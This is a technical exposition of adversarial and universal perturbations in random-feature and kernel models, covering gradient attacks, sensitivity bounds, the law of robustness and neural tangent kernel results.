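# Universal adversarial perturbations in random-feature models, and non-robust features

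## Random features, kernels and adversarial perturbations

A random-feature model is a machine-learning model with two layers. The first multiplies the input by fixed random weights, and the second takes a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts only the weights in that sum. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a model's prediction. A universal perturbation is a single change that does this to a large share of all inputs. Neural networks are vulnerable to both, but there are few exact theorems about trained networks. Random-feature models are simple enough for such theorems and still reproduce some of what networks do. Both kinds of perturbation are also relevant to the study of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

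### The random-feature model and its kernel

In symbols the model is

f(x) = θ·φ(Vx).

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. V is a random matrix with k rows and d columns, φ is a nonlinear function, such as tanh, that acts on each entry of Vx separately, and θ holds the k trainable weights, often called the readout. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) draw each entry of V from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so that the coordinates of Vx stay around size one when those of x do. The model is nonlinear in x but linear in θ, so fitting it with squared error is ordinary least squares, which has an explicit solution. But the features φ(Vx) never adapt to the task; as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes, all the learning happens in the output coefficients.

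The model began as a way to save computing time. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training points:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_N K(x, x_N).

Support vector machines are the best-known kernel method. With N training points in d dimensions, one prediction takes on the order of N·d operations, and training has to handle an N-by-N table of similarities. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) wrote that training a nonlinear support vector machine on half a million examples could take days, even on a powerful workstation. They proposed replacing the kernel K with D random features z(x), chosen so that z(x)·z(x′) ≈ K(x, x′), and fitting a linear model to those features. A prediction then takes about D + d operations, regardless of the size of the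 training set.

Their main construction handles kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′, such as the Gaussian kernel. One draws a random direction ω from the kernel's Fourier transform and computes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each input x. For two inputs x and x′, multiplying the two cosines, multiplying the two sines and adding the products gives cos(ω·(x − x′)), whose average over ω is exactly K(x, x′). A single ω gives a noisy estimate, but averaging over D of them reduces the noise quickly. For any fixed pair of inputs, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2). With 1,000 directions, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is below 1.4%.

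In practice the trade was often good and sometimes poor. On a census dataset of 32,000 people, Rahimi and Recht reached 14.9% test error in 9 seconds with 500 such features, where an exact support vector machine had 15.1% and needed 7 minutes. On 522,000 forest-cover records, 5,000 sinusoidal features left an error of 11.6%, against 2.2% for an exact machine that ran for 44 hours. (A second type of random feature, built from random grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes.)

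The same averaging works for a general φ. Take two inputs, compute their features, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and average over the k random rows of V. As k grows, the law of large numbers drives this average to

K(x, x′) = E[φ(v·x) φ(v·x′)],

where the expectation runs over one random row v. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use this identity to define random feature classifiers as approximations to kernel machines. The limit is exact: *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for any finite number of training points and any finite input dimension, the infinitely wide random-feature model is the same thing as regression with this kernel. At finite width the kernel fluctuates around its mean. The fitted readout depends on the kernel nonlinearly, so, as *Loop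 Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) points out, knowing the mean kernel is not enough to know the average error. A theorem about the kernel limit therefore needs a separate argument before it covers a model with finite k.

When k exceeds the number of training points N, there are usually infinitely many readouts θ that fit the training labels perfectly, and one has to say which of them training finds. Stack the feature vectors of the training points as the rows of a matrix Φ, with N rows and k columns, let Y be the list of labels, and write K = ΦΦᵀ for the N-by-N matrix of similarities between training points. If K is invertible, gradient descent started from θ = 0 converges to

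θ = ΦᵀK⁻¹Y.

This is the minimum-norm fit, the shortest θ that reproduces every label. It fits because Φθ = ΦΦᵀK⁻¹Y = Y. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector orthogonal to every row of Φ, which makes that fit longer. Gradient descent finds this solution because each step is a combination of the rows of Φ and so never adds an orthogonal component.

Substituting the solution into the model gives the prediction f(x) = φ(Vx)·ΦᵀK⁻¹Y at a new point x. This is a sum of similarities between x and the training points, weighted by α = K⁻¹Y. So a random-feature model trained this way is a kernel machine with a random kernel, at any width.

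Unlike random-feature models, neural networks train their hidden weights, but in one regime they too reduce to kernel machines. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network is the dot product of its gradients with respect to all its weights, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved for fully connected networks that this kernel, which is random at the start and normally shifts during training, becomes deterministic and stays constant as the layers grow infinitely wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the term lazy training more generally for any model that behaves throughout training like its linearisation at the starting weights. They traced this behaviour to the scale of the model's output rather than to width, showing that almost any smooth model trains lazily if its output starts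 at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. A random-feature model is lazy by construction, because its gradient with respect to θ is just φ(Vx). In a wide two-layer network, training the first layer adds a second term to the NTK, which is given in the lecture notes by Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), *Kernels, Data & Physics*. This kernel is richer but still stays fixed during training. However, Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional image networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and concluded that laziness probably does not explain why such networks succeed.

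### Perturbations, budgets and gradient attacks

A perturbation δ counts as small if its norm is at most a budget ε. An attacker may add any such δ to the input, and succeeds if the predicted class changes. Most of the literature uses the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε.

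Attackers usually search for δ by making the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) as large as the budget permits. For a small δ, the loss changes by roughly δ·g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under an ℓ∞ budget each coordinate may move by ε independently of the others, so the best move is to push every one of them in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε·sign(g).

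This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Under an ℓ2 budget, the corresponding step is ε·g/‖g‖. The method needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed test images. For photographs, ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

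The one-step attack trusts the linear approximation across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent does not. It takes a short step along the sign of the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again, and whenever it leaves the allowed region it moves back to the nearest allowed point:

x ← Π(x + a·sign(g)),

with step size a and Π for the projection. Typical settings in the notes by Cagnetta and colleagues are ε = 8/255, a = 2/255 and 40 steps for the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

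A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at that input, but a failed one proves little, since the search may have missed a better perturbation. To see how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, which suggests that gradient methods seldom miss much, though the experiment could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. Current work tends to refine the same method. For example, Yadav and colleagues attack kernel machines with AutoPGD, which adapts the step size during the search, and run gradient-free attacks as a check.

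### Small compared with what

A perturbation of length 1 may be negligible or enormous, depending on the length of the input. An input with d coordinates of about size one has length about √d, so an input with 10,000 such coordinates has length about 100. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over that input changes each coordinate by 0.01. If the same input is rescaled to length 1, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce it to zero.

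Bombari and colleagues therefore allow the attacker a fraction of the input's norm that should not depend on d. Changing every pixel by 5% is the same relative change in a small image and a large one, although its Euclidean length grows like √d. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, are stricter and call an attack small only if its size divided by the average norm of an input goes to zero as d grows. Under either convention, a theorem that a model breaks under perturbations of constant length shows a severe weakness if the inputs have length √d. The same result would be much less significant for inputs of length one.

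Changing every coordinate by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.7.

### Universal perturbations and the linear classifier

All the attacks so far start from one particular input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single vector v, within a fixed budget, could change the predicted label of most natural images. The fooling rate of v is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when v is added. They computed such vectors for six image classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 (the average image has an ℓ∞ norm of about 250) and measured fooling rates between 77.8% and 93.7% on images not used to compute the vectors.

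The fooling rate compares the prediction on x + v with the prediction on x, not with the true label. An image that the model already misclassified therefore counts as fooled if the prediction changes at all. Some papers use a slightly different criterion. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), for example, requires a wrong label on a large fraction of inputs. It also notes that no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from the rest.

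The fooling rate of a universal perturbation v cannot exceed the share of inputs on which tailored attacks with the same budget could fool the model, because v is itself an adversarial perturbation for every input on which it succeeds. But a universal perturbation is more convenient for the attacker. Once found, it only has to be added to each input, whereas a tailored attack needs a new search every time, with access to the model or a substitute for it.

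The linear classifier is the simplest model that shows both kinds of attack. It predicts one class when the score w·x is positive and the other when it is negative. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever x is. The gradient of the score is w at every input, so the best direction of attack is the same everywhere, up to sign. If the ℓ2 norm of δ can be at most ε, the best perturbation is ±ε·w/‖w‖. If the limit is on the ℓ∞ norm instead, the best perturbation is ±ε·sign(w), which the gradient sign method finds exactly because the score is linear in x.

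The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is perpendicular to it and determines how large ε must be. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack based on repeated linear approximation, describes this perturbation as the projection of x onto the boundary, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula −f(x)·w/‖w‖². Its length is |w·x|/‖w‖. Relative to the length of x, the smallest successful attack therefore has size equal to the absolute cosine of the angle between x and w. For a random x in d dimensions, that cosine is around 1/√d, or 1% when d is 10,000. A linear classifier resists small attacks only to the extent that the data align with its weights much better than random vectors would.

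Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point for the ℓ∞ budget. If the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·d, which grows with the dimension d for a fixed ε. They trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% on clean images to 99%.

That 99% depends on choosing the sign according to the digit. A single fixed vector pushes every score in the same direction, so it can flip inputs on one side of the boundary but pushes those on the other side further into their own class. With two equally common classes, its fooling rate is therefore at most about one half. The limit is higher with more classes. For example, a vector that pushes every input towards one of ten equally common classes could change up to 90% of the predictions.

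Goodfellow and colleagues generalized from the linear case two years before the work on universal perturbations. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point it starts from, which is why one perturbation can work on many clean examples. In a random-feature model, the gradient varies with x, but for many choices of φ, part of the output is a fixed linear function of the input, called the model's linear component. Adding a given vector to any input changes this component by the same amount.

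## Why random-feature regression is sensitive to small perturbations

For a linear classifier, the smallest successful attack is about 1/√d of the input's length, unless the data align with the weights. The gradient of a random-feature model varies with the input, so extending this result to such models requires a measure of fragility that works for any differentiable model, and a bound on that measure for the readout that training finds.

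### Sensitivity

Suppose the outputs of a model f are of about size one, as they are when the labels are +1 and −1, and let the attacker move a test input z by at most a fraction c of its length. To first order, the best move is along the gradient, and it changes the output by c·S(z), where

S(z) = ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖.

Bombari and colleagues call this number the sensitivity, S, of the model at z. Since c is a fixed fraction such as 5%, the sensitivity of a robust model has to stay bounded as the dimension d grows. At S = 2, a 5% perturbation shifts the output by about 0.1. At S = 200, the same calculation gives a shift of 10, and a shift of 2 is already enough to turn an output of +1 into −1.

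Changing units multiplies ‖z‖ and divides the gradient by the same factor, so the sensitivity S stays the same, and results for inputs of length 1 can be compared with results for inputs of length √d. A linear classifier with random weights and scores of about size one has a sensitivity of about √d, so a model with sensitivity of order √d is about as fragile as that classifier.

Sensitivity is a local, first-order quantity, so a steep gradient at z changes the prediction much only if the slope stays steep for far enough along the perturbation. Much of the theory instead uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness at every input, but a large one proves little, because the steep region may be so small that hardly any input falls in it, as Dohmatob (2021) pointed out in *Fundamental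 tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy labels closely. For N training inputs of length about one in d dimensions, and a model with p parameters, the bound is

Lip(f) ≳ √(Nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. "Closely" means that the training error is below the variance of the label noise, so the model has fitted some of the noise. Fitting N labels at all takes about N parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about N·d.

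The proof is a counting argument, and it is simplest for random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cluster tightly around their mean, so the function cannot be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another. At least one of those two sets has probability below about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits all N random labels is at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about Nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound that L must be at least about √(Nd/p).

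The clustering property is called isoperimetry. Gaussian vectors and points spread uniformly over a sphere both have it. Without this assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives only the weaker bound √(N/p), so on some data a number of parameters proportional to N may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law of robustness from squared error to a broad family of losses that includes the common ones for classification.

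Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with results on real datasets, though they called the comparison highly speculative. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, they guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts N·d at around one to ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robustly trained networks became accurate somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The ranges overlap, but the overlap depends heavily on the guessed dimension.

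The law is a necessary condition, and a simple construction shows that it cannot be improved much. Take the sum of smooth bumps, one of height yᵢ around each training point xᵢ. Storing the points and labels takes N(d + 1) numbers, and the Lipschitz constant stays bounded because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart. For the same reason, nearly every new input lies outside all the bumps, where the output is zero, so the function is useless for prediction even though it is smooth and fits the data.

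N·d parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. A random-feature model has k trainable parameters, so the law gives a lower bound of order √(Nd/k). When k is much larger than N·d, this bound is close to zero, so under the law a wide enough random-feature model could be robust.

### Random features stay sensitive at any width

Bombari and colleagues proved that it usually is not. They consider the minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent reaches from θ = 0, and they assume the following:

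- The inputs have length √d, mean zero and the clustering property above.
- The labels are yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where g is any target function and the errors eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ > 0.
- The number of features k is much larger than both N and d, and N is much smaller than d^(3/2), in each case with some logarithmic factors to spare.
- The activation φ is nonlinear and smooth, and its average slope E[φ′(ρ)] is not zero, where ρ is a standard normal variable.

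Then, at a fresh test input z, with probability approaching one,

S(z) = Ω(N^(1/6)),

which means that the sensitivity is at least a constant times N^(1/6). The width k does not appear. (It does have an upper limit, since (log k)⁸ must be much smaller than d, but as d grows this leaves room for far more than N·d features.) All these conditions describe how the sizes grow relative to each other, so nobody can check them at a single value of d.

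The average slope E[φ′(ρ)] measures how much of φ is linear, because it is the slope of the line that best fits φ(ρ) in squared error. It is positive for tanh, the sigmoid and smoothed versions of ReLU, max(0, t). It is zero for even functions such as t² or the cosine, because the slopes on the two sides of zero cancel.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the trained model is linear in the labels. Differentiating f(z) = φ(Vz)·ΦᵀK⁻¹Y with respect to z gives

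∇f(z) = A(z)Y,

where A(z) is a matrix with d rows and N columns that does not depend on the labels. Its i-th column is the amount by which the gradient at z would change if the label of training point i went up by one.

**Fitting the noise.** The labels consist of the signal g and the errors e, so the gradient is A(z)g + A(z)e. Because the errors are independent, the length of A(z)e is close to σ‖A(z)‖_F, where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The signal part could cancel this only by pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, which is very unlikely because the errors are independent of the signal. With high probability, therefore,

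S(z) ≥ (σ/2)·‖z‖·‖A(z)‖_F.

The bound does not depend on the target function. A model that fits every label exactly also fits the errors in them, and those errors affect the slope of its output at new inputs. If the labels contain no noise, σ is zero and the bound is trivial.

**Splitting off the kernel.** The matrix A(z) contains K⁻¹, the inverse of the kernel matrix, which is awkward because the average feature vector usually gives K one enormous eigenvalue. Bombari and colleagues subtract that average from the training features. They write Φ̃ for the centred features and K̃ = Φ̃Φ̃ᵀ for the centred kernel matrix, and show that the subtraction changes ‖A(z)‖_F by at most the order of √(N + d)/d. What remains is K̃⁻¹ multiplied by

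M(z) = ∇φ(Vz)ᵀΦ̃ᵀ,

which they call the interaction matrix, since it combines the slopes of the features at z with the features of the training points. Dividing its norm by the largest eigenvalue of K̃ gives a lower bound on ‖A(z)‖_F, apart from that error.

**Estimating the interaction matrix.** Column i of M(z) is a sum over the k random features. A feature with weight vector v contributes v·φ′(v·z)·φ̃(v·xᵢ), where φ̃ is the centred activation. In high dimensions, z and xᵢ are nearly perpendicular, so v·z and v·xᵢ behave like two independent normal variables. The average contribution then works out to E[φ′]²·xᵢ/d. Summing over k features makes column i approximately

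(k/d)·E[φ′]²·xᵢ,

a multiple of the training input itself. Since xᵢ has length √d, the column has length about E[φ′]²·k/√d, and N such columns give ‖M(z)‖_F ≈ E[φ′]²·k√N/√d. When the average slope is zero, this leading term vanishes and the norm is much smaller.

### The size of the bound

The largest eigenvalue of K̃ is at most of order k(N + d)/d. Dividing the norm of the interaction matrix by it gives

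‖A(z)‖_F ≳ (k√N/√d) · d/(k(N + d)) = √(Nd)/(N + d).

The width cancels. Extra features enlarge the interaction matrix and the kernel in the same proportion, so they leave the ratio alone. Multiplying by ‖z‖ = √d and by the noise level gives

S(z) ≳ σ·d√N/(N + d).

When N is below d, the denominator is about d and the bound is of order σ√N. The centring error adds only a constant. The bound has the right order in this range, because the smallest eigenvalue of K̃ is of order k, which limits the noise contribution to order √N. Increasing the number of training points from 100 to 10,000, with d larger still, makes the noise contribution about ten times as large.

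When N is above d, the denominator is about N and the bound becomes σ·d/√N, which falls as N grows. The same happens in ordinary linear regression, where examples beyond the first d average out the noise in the coefficients. Ignoring constants, the bound is √d at N = d, the same level as a random linear classifier, and falls to d^(1/4), or N^(1/6), at N = d^(3/2). For d = 10,000, it falls from 100 at N = 10,000 to 10 at N = 1,000,000.

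The N^(1/6) in the theorem is therefore the bound's lowest value over the permitted range of N, and the bound is much higher for most of that range. The proof breaks down where the bound reaches this lowest value, at N = d^(3/2). After multiplication by √d, the centring error is of order √(N/d) when N is above d, so at N = d^(3/2) it becomes as large as d/√N. Bombari and colleagues left open whether the restriction on N can be relaxed.

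The theorem shows that the gradient is steep. The definition of sensitivity also relies on the expectation that the gradient stays steep until the prediction flips, which the theorem does not prove. The theorem covers only ordinary least-squares training on clean inputs, so adversarially trained models need a separate analysis.

### Simulations and the choice of activation

In simulations, Bombari and colleagues drew Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000, used N = 400, 800 and 1,600 training points, and averaged over ten trials. As they added features, the sensitivity levelled off with a tanh activation, but with x² it was much lower and kept falling. They found a similar difference when they trained on two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images, which may not satisfy the assumptions about the data.

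x² fails two conditions of the theorem because its average slope is zero and its slope is unbounded. The cosine is a cleaner test because it violates only the condition on the average slope. It also gave much lower sensitivities than softplus, its counterpart in that experiment, which is a smooth version of ReLU with an average slope of 1/2. Bombari and colleagues measured this low sensitivity for random features with even activations, but they have no theorem that bounds it from above.

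They do have one for the neural tangent kernel. Here the model is the linearisation of a two-layer network in which training adjusts the hidden weights and leaves the output weights fixed at +1 and −1. Every hidden neuron has a twin with the same starting weights and the opposite output weight, so the network's output is exactly zero before training. With 2k hidden neurons there are p = 2kd trainable parameters. If φ is even, k is at most of order d and N is at most of order k, then

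S(z) = O(log k·√(Nd/p)).

This equals the lower bound of Bubeck and Sellke, apart from the logarithm. The model is robust once p exceeds N·d by a modest factor, for any labels of ordinary size, noisy or not. Gradient descent on the network itself reaches a similar solution in the lazy regime, so the result also holds for a class of two-layer networks. It confirms an earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that such networks can reach the bound, though for a slightly different measure of robustness.

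The proof multiplies four upper bounds. When N is below k, these are about √(kd) for the norm of the model's interaction matrix (up to the logarithm), 1/(kd) for the inverse kernel, √N for the label vector and √d for the input. Their product is √(N/k), or √(Nd/p) up to a constant. The evenness of φ matters for the first bound. If φ is even, then φ′ is odd, and the products φ′(v·z)φ′(v·xᵢ) average to zero for nearly perpendicular z and xᵢ. A sum of k such terms is then of order √k, where it could otherwise be of order k.

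This result has two limitations. First, robustness requires k to be well above N, but the theorem requires k to be at most of order d, so it proves robustness only when there are fewer training points than dimensions. Second, with an even activation, both this tangent-kernel model and a random-feature model give the same output at x and −x, so neither can represent a linear function of the input. Part of the tangent-kernel model's robustness comes from having no linear component.

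The two theorems differ in both the trained layer and the activation, so they alone do not show which difference matters. The simulations suggest that the activation does. With tanh, the tangent-kernel model also levelled off, at a sensitivity about ten times as high as with x².

### Memorized noise in other kernel models

Dohmatob had earlier derived related trade-offs for inputs on the unit sphere. The measure is again a gradient norm, taken along the sphere and averaged (as a root mean square) over all inputs. Up to logarithms, the central inequality is

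average gradient norm ≳ (noise floor − training error)·√N′,

where the noise floor is the lowest test error that any model could reach. The inequality covers every weighted sum of similarities to the training points, including ridge regression. Fragility therefore grows gradually as the training error falls below the noise floor, and an exact fit is simply the far end.

For random features, N′ equals N, both at infinite width with d at least of order N and at finite width with k proportional to d. For the tangent kernel, N′ equals N at infinite width and N/k at finite width, again with k proportional to d. Dohmatob also showed that the minimum-norm fit attains the bound in several of these cases.

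For infinitely wide random features this gives √N, the same order as the theorem of Bombari and colleagues when N is below d. Their theorem also covers finite-width models with many more features than dimensions, where Dohmatob's finite-width bound does not apply. It extends to N above d and holds with high probability at a single test input, whereas Dohmatob's bounds concern an average. The infinite-width bound for the tangent kernel covers activations such as ReLU, so width alone does not make a ReLU tangent kernel robust. This again suggests that the robustness above was largely due to the even activation.

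The same cause operates in low dimensions, but through a different mechanism. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) keep d fixed and let N grow. They define adversarial risk as the expected squared gap between the true value at an input and the worst prediction within distance r of it. For the minimum-norm fit of a deep ReLU tangent kernel to labels with Gaussian noise, they prove that this risk is at least a constant times log(N·r^d), provided N·r^d tends to infinity.

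The quantity N·r^d is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. The attacker can move the input onto the one with the largest label error, and a model that exactly fits the training labels reproduces that error. The largest of m Gaussian errors grows like √(log m), so its square grows like log m. This attack is impractical in high dimensions. With r = 0.1 and d = 1,000, it would take about 10^1000 training points to have one within reach. Hou and colleagues leave the case of growing d open.

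They also prove that stopping gradient descent early avoids the problem. With a suitable stopping time, the adversarial risk falls as fast as for any estimator, at the rate

N^(−2s/(2s + d)) + r^(2·min(1, s)),

where s measures the smoothness of the true function. The first term is the ordinary error of learning from N examples, and the second is the unavoidable cost of an attacker who can move the input. On one-dimensional and five-dimensional synthetic data and on a diabetes dataset with ten variables, the risk first fell and then rose again as training continued. Bubeck and Sellke had likewise suggested early stopping as a way around their law, since the law applies only below the noise level. So the case against random features is really a case against fitting noisy labels exactly, and least squares with many features does that unless one stops it.

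### Fragility left over from the starting weights

Lazy training can produce a fragile model even without label noise. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks of width m with standard random starting weights. They define the lazy regime as the set of networks in which no neuron's weight vector has moved more than a constant divided by √m from its starting value. They prove that, for any given input of length 1 and dimension d, one gradient step of length O(1/√d) flips the prediction of every network in that set, with high probability over the starting weights. The proof requires m to be between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24).

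This holds however the network was trained, so adversarial training also fails if it leaves the weights this close to their starting values. It follows that, for any distribution of inputs on the sphere, at least 90% of inputs are misclassified or can be made so by a perturbation of that size, up to logarithmic factors.

This seems to contradict the robust tangent-kernel model of Bombari and colleagues, which is also lazy. The two cases differ mainly in their initial weights. A network with ordinary random weights already computes a random function before training, with outputs of size one and a gradient of length about √d at inputs of length 1. Lazy training adds a correction to this function, but the weights move too little to flatten the gradient. Pairing each neuron with one that cancels its output makes the initial function zero, so the trained network doesn't inherit that sensitivity.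 The title of the paper by Wang and colleagues is therefore too broad, because their theorem shows a conflict between robustness and lazy training only for networks that start from ordinary random weights. In their experiments, robust accuracy dropped sharply at perturbations of around 1/√d and improved when they let the weights move further.

Random-feature regression from θ = 0 also starts with zero output. Its sensitivity comes from fitting the labels, and the theorem of Bombari and colleagues would be vacuous without label noise.

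### Untrained random networks

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, analyse the kind of random function that Wang and colleagues found in lazy networks. Their model is a two-layer network with random weights in both layers, which is a random-feature model whose readout θ is drawn at random instead of fitted. Earlier proofs by Daniely and Shacham, Bubeck and colleagues, and Bartlett and colleagues needed limits on the width. Montanari and Wu removed those limits and allowed almost any activation of polynomial growth. They prove that, for a fixed input of length √d, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with probability tending to one. The step only has to be slightly longer than a constant, so it is a vanishing fraction of the input's length as d grows. They prove a similar result for deeper networks.

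The difficulty in their proof is that the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function being attacked. The slopes φ′(Vx) depend on V only through Vx, and the part of V that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of Vx and still completely random. Given Vx, the gradient at x is therefore a small multiple of x plus a Gaussian vector perpendicular to x, with total length of order one. The sensitivity is then of order √d, the same as for a random linear classifier. The proof then conditions on further projections of V to show that the function stays nearly linear far enough along the gradient to change sign.

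Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Their weight matrices are therefore far less random, and proofs for them came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses a symmetry argument. Rotating the channels of the input (the list of numbers at each position) does not change the distribution of a random convolutional network, so evaluating a random network at a fixed input is like evaluating a fixed network at a randomly rotated input. If the activation is odd, the output is positive on half of the rotated inputs and negative on the other half. In high dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space, so a small perturbation can change the output's sign.

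This argument places no restriction on width, but it gives no method for finding the perturbation. Its distance bound is also weak for a colour image with three channels, because the relative perturbation for the least favourable inputs is of order one over the square root of the number of channels.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps under stronger assumptions. They prove that for an input with d coordinates in total, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step of length O(‖x‖/√d) flips the prediction with probability at least 0.95. The step can't be much shorter in general, because a random linear classifier already requires that length. They assume a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and constant depth. They also assume that the number of channels doesn't grow much from layer to layer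 and that each layer has more channels than a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions.

Their argument uses three bounds that hold with high probability: the output at x is at most some constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within distance 2a/C. Following the gradient downhill over that distance lowers the output at a rate of at least 2C/3, for a total of at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. Wang and colleagues use the same three bounds for lazy networks. The theorem on trained random features lacks the third bound, which limits how fast the gradient changes.

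### One input at a time

None of these theorems proves that a universal perturbation exists. Each one bounds the gradient at a single input or shows that a sign change lies nearby. Even if sensitivity is large at every input, the perturbation that works may differ from one input to the next. This happens with the quadratic function f(x) = xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix with independent normal entries of standard deviation 1/d. At inputs of length √d, its outputs are of about size one and its gradient 2Bx has length about 2, so the sensitivity is about 2√d. But the gradients at two unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular, so a perturbation chosen to change the output at one input has almost no first-order effect on the output at the other.

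Universality requires the gradients at different inputs to share a direction. They may do so in random-feature models whose activation function has a nonzero average slope, because the leading term in the estimate of the interaction matrix, (k/d)·E[φ′]²·xᵢ, does not depend on the test input z.

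## Why one perturbation can change many predictions

There appears to be no published theorem on universal perturbations of trained random-feature models, but expansions that researchers already use for other purposes imply that such perturbations exist. The gradients share a direction that comes from the model's linear component. This direction is nearly the same as the one identified in a theorem about trained ReLU networks.

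### The linear component of a random-feature model

For an input x of length √d and a random row v of V, the product v·x behaves like a standard normal variable ρ. One can therefore split any activation into a constant, a straight line and a remainder:

φ(t) = μ0 + μ1·t + r(t).

Here μ0 = E[φ(ρ)] and μ1 = E[ρφ(ρ)], which makes the remainder r(ρ) average to zero and leaves it uncorrelated with ρ. Integration by parts gives μ1 = E[φ′(ρ)], the average slope that the sensitivity theorem requires to be nonzero. Substituting the split into the model gives

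f(x) = constant + β·x + R(x), with β = μ1·Vᵀθ and R(x) = θ·r(Vx).

A step along −β therefore lowers the output at every input, apart from what the remainder R does.

The training data determine β. The minimum-norm readout is θ = Φᵀα with α = K⁻¹Y, so Vᵀθ is a weighted sum of the vectors Vᵀφ(Vxᵢ), one for each training point. When k is much larger than d, the same averaging as for the interaction matrix makes each of these vectors approximately (k/d)·μ1·xᵢ, which gives

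β ≈ (k/d)·μ1²·(α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N).

With N well below d, random inputs and equally common labels, the weights αᵢ also become simple. The training points are then nearly perpendicular, so K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, apart from a constant that the balanced labels cancel. Each αᵢ is therefore proportional to yᵢ. Writing μ2² for the variance of r(ρ), one gets

β ≈ (s/d)·(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N), where s = μ1²/(μ1² + μ2²).

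For tanh, s is about 0.93. Up to scale, β is the sum of the positive training inputs minus the sum of the negative ones.

How far a step along −β gets depends on how much of the output is linear. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, used the same split to analyse random-feature regression with a ReLU activation and Gaussian inputs, trained on perturbed data. They proved that replacing the remainders r(v·x) with independent Gaussian noise leaves the model's error under attack unchanged in the limit where N, k and d grow in proportion. With this replacement, the variance of the output over random inputs is

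‖β‖² + μ2²‖θ‖²,

and the first term is the linear part. For N well below d, it is about s²N/d, while the second is at most about N/k. A model with far more features than dimensions is therefore almost entirely linear at fresh inputs, even though it bends enough near the training points to fit every label. If k is comparable to d, the two terms can be of similar size.

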